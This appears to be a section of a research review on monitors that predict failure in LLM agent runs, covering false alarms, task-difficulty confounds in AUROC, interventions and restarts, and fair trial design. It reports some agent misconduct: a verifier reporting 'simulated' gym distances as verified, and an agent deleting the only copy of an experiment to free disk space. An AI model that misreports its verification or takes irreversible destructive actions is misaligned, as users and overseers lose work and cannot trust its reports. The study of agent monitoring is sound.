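A false-alarm rate of 2% to 3% may be acceptable when many runs are failing, but when few are, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as with labels for rare failures. Suppose a monitor with 28.8% recall and a 2.5% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 runs, of which 300 are already lost. It raises about 86 correct alarms and 18 false ones, for a precision of 83%. If only 30 runs are lost, it raises about 9 correct alarms and 24 false ones, and precision falls to 26%. A monitor that is useful for a weak agent could therefore be a nuisance for a reliable one.

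Early alarms are more likely to be false, because fewer runs are lost at step 3 than at step 20. Checking repeatedly adds more false alarms. If ten checks of a sound run each had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 22% of sound runs would trigger at least one. In practice, false alarms are probably less independent, and a monitor can wait for several alarms before acting, but waiting leaves the agent less time to recover.

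### Predicting failure from the first half of a run

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* tests whether AutoTraceGT's behaviour categories can predict failure. A model read the first half of each run and marked which categories and combinations of categories were present. A classifier trained on other runs then used these marks to predict the outcome. The researchers compared this method with asking a model directly for a prediction, and with a simpler codebook that a model had written from a few example runs.

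The table shows the AUROC results with GPT-5. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Customer service | Web browsing | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.550 | 0.679 | 0.804 |
| Simpler codebook | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.708 |
| AutoTraceGT's codebook | 0.596 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
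| Both codebooks | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.785 |

AutoTraceGT's codebook beat direct prediction in 10 of 12 comparisons across four models and three datasets. Both exceptions were in software engineering. On customer-service runs, the simpler codebook beat AutoTraceGT's with all four models.

A live monitor could not repeat this test exactly, because the halfway point is unknown until the run ends. The cut-off can also reveal the run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that an existing predictor scored 0.63 when given the first quarter of each run, but 0.57 when given a similar number of turns chosen without using the run's length. The effect may be smaller for AutoTraceGT, whose features record behaviours, but a behaviour still has more chances to appear in half of a long run than in half of a short one.

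### A bad run or a hard task?

A predictor can also score well by recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two Django tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could score well on these attempts without reading any of the runs, by giving each attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9.

Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly and gives equal scores in the other 18. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

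The same thing happens in real datasets. The next table covers 80,036 runs by SWE-agent with three Llama models. The "within task" column compares only attempts by the same model at the same task.

| What the predictor saw | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, within task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
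| Only the failure rate of other attempts | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In every dataset, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to compute the pooled score involved different tasks or models. The researchers also tested EarlyEval, a released monitor. It scored 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but after five steps its variants scored only 0.45 to 0.52 within tasks.

The within-task figures improve later in a run, at least for weaker agents. On 67,074 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, they stayed at about 0.5 through twenty turns. In another dataset, which covers 17 models, the figure for full runs was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These models differ in more than ability, but the trend suggests monitoring could become harder as agents improve.

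AutoTraceGT did not include a within-task comparison. It split training and test data by run, so both sets could have contained attempts at the same task, and its scores may partly reflect task difficulty. Zhao's low false-alarm rate is better evidence that the monitor was responding to the run, but it doesn't come from a within-task comparison either.

Recognising hard tasks can still help decide how to allocate computation. In a simulation with recorded runs and a budget of 2 million tokens, one policy favoured tasks that needed few tokens and that another model had often solved. It solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn. But stopping runs after five turns became worthwhile only when a monitor's within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, and real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 at that stage.

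### Evidence that agents did not use

More hopeful results come from the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and in 32 the evidence was there when the fault entered the run. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 others, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 more, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier described the distances to some gyms as "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

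This shows that failed runs contain evidence a monitor could use, but not that a monitor could find it in time. Claude had the information that every run had failed and which belief was wrong, so it could look for evidence against that belief. The study included no successful runs, so it can't show how often similar evidence appears in them. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs, but they did not run one to test this.

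An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that still relied on the same false belief.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that feedback from the environment can matter more than whether an agent notices its own mistake. After making a first mistake, software-engineering agents overlooked it in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the error. Agents doing terminal tasks usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers treat this contrast as tentative because it rests on smaller samples.

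### What happens when a monitor intervenes

An intervention can rescue a failing run or spoil a good one. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the overall effect as

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The monitor helps only if p > d / (r + d), where p is the failure rate without the monitor, r is the share of failures it turns into successes, and d is the share of successes it turns into failures.

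One monitor that predicts failure during a run had an AUROC of 0.94 in tests done beforehand, though these covered only 21 tasks and pooled different tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On multi-step questions, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, and GLM-4.7's by at most 4 percentage points. On household tasks that Qwen-3-8B nearly always failed, the warning raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

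A 50-task pilot had predicted that gain. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the monitor turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 points. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same rates would have produced a loss of 22 points. The 56% is a rough estimate because the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks per pass on average.

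The timing of the interruptions seems to have caused much of the harm. On the multi-step questions, nearly all the spoiled runs came from interventions at the first or second step, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 51% when the monitor decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions occurred equally often but at random.

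In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had better results with a monitor that raises no alarms during the first 20 steps. They trained it partly on how many of the required tests the agent's code passed at each stage. After an alarm, the agent starts again without its old conversation, but it can inspect and use the code changes from the stopped attempt.

They tested this on 100 coding tasks, with five runs each by Qwen3.6-27B, allowing the monitor to stop about a quarter of the good runs. The published percentages imply the following counts for the 500 runs:

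| Response to an alarm | Failing runs saved | Good runs spoiled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 66.6% |
| Restart from nothing | 23 | 22 | 66.8% |
| Restart with the old code changes available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% |

The comparison between the two restarts is good evidence that preserving partial work makes false alarms less harmful. The restart with the better result used 43.8% more tokens than running the agent once, and the test covered only one benchmark and one scaffold.

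A restart also has to come at the right time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used replay to find 30 runs worth abandoning and the step at which to abandon each one. In 240 fresh attempts with the remaining budget, agents succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if they had continued. But restarting at the step blamed by a language-model judge lowered expected success across the whole test set by 3 to 8 points, depending on the judge. GPT-6.1 Sol's choices lowered it by 4 points. On failed runs, the judges chose late steps or no step.

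Rahman and colleagues avoid interruptions by choosing among finished runs. They trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on runs in which people had labelled each step as correct or incorrect. Scout scores several attempts at a task, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts chosen this way succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent.

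These gains show that Scout judges runs well, but not that knowing the faulty step helped, because the system uses only its estimate of whether the whole run is correct. Rahman and colleagues propose using Scout during a run in future work. Vasudev's results suggest that choosing between finished runs may have more potential than intervening during one. For the three models tested, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have gained 4 to 8 points, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would have gained 7 to 11.

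### Testing a monitor fairly

A trial could settle much of this by counting the failing runs a monitor rescues and the successful runs it causes to fail. Comparing one monitored run with one unmonitored run per task would exaggerate both numbers, because results vary between runs. Even without a monitor, an agent that solves a task half the time will fail and then succeed in 25% of pairs of attempts, and succeed and then fail in another 25%.

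Researchers could instead replay each run several times from the alarm, with and without the intervention. The trial should also include interventions at random steps and alarms based only on task difficulty. If either worked as well as the monitor, the monitor's analysis of the run would have added nothing. Unmonitored agents should get the same total number of tokens as monitored ones.

Monitors can also prevent damage in runs that succeed. In one of Rahman's examples, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large folder that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Blocking the deletion would not have improved that score and might have lowered it, so researchers should count irreversible damage separately when they evaluate monitors.
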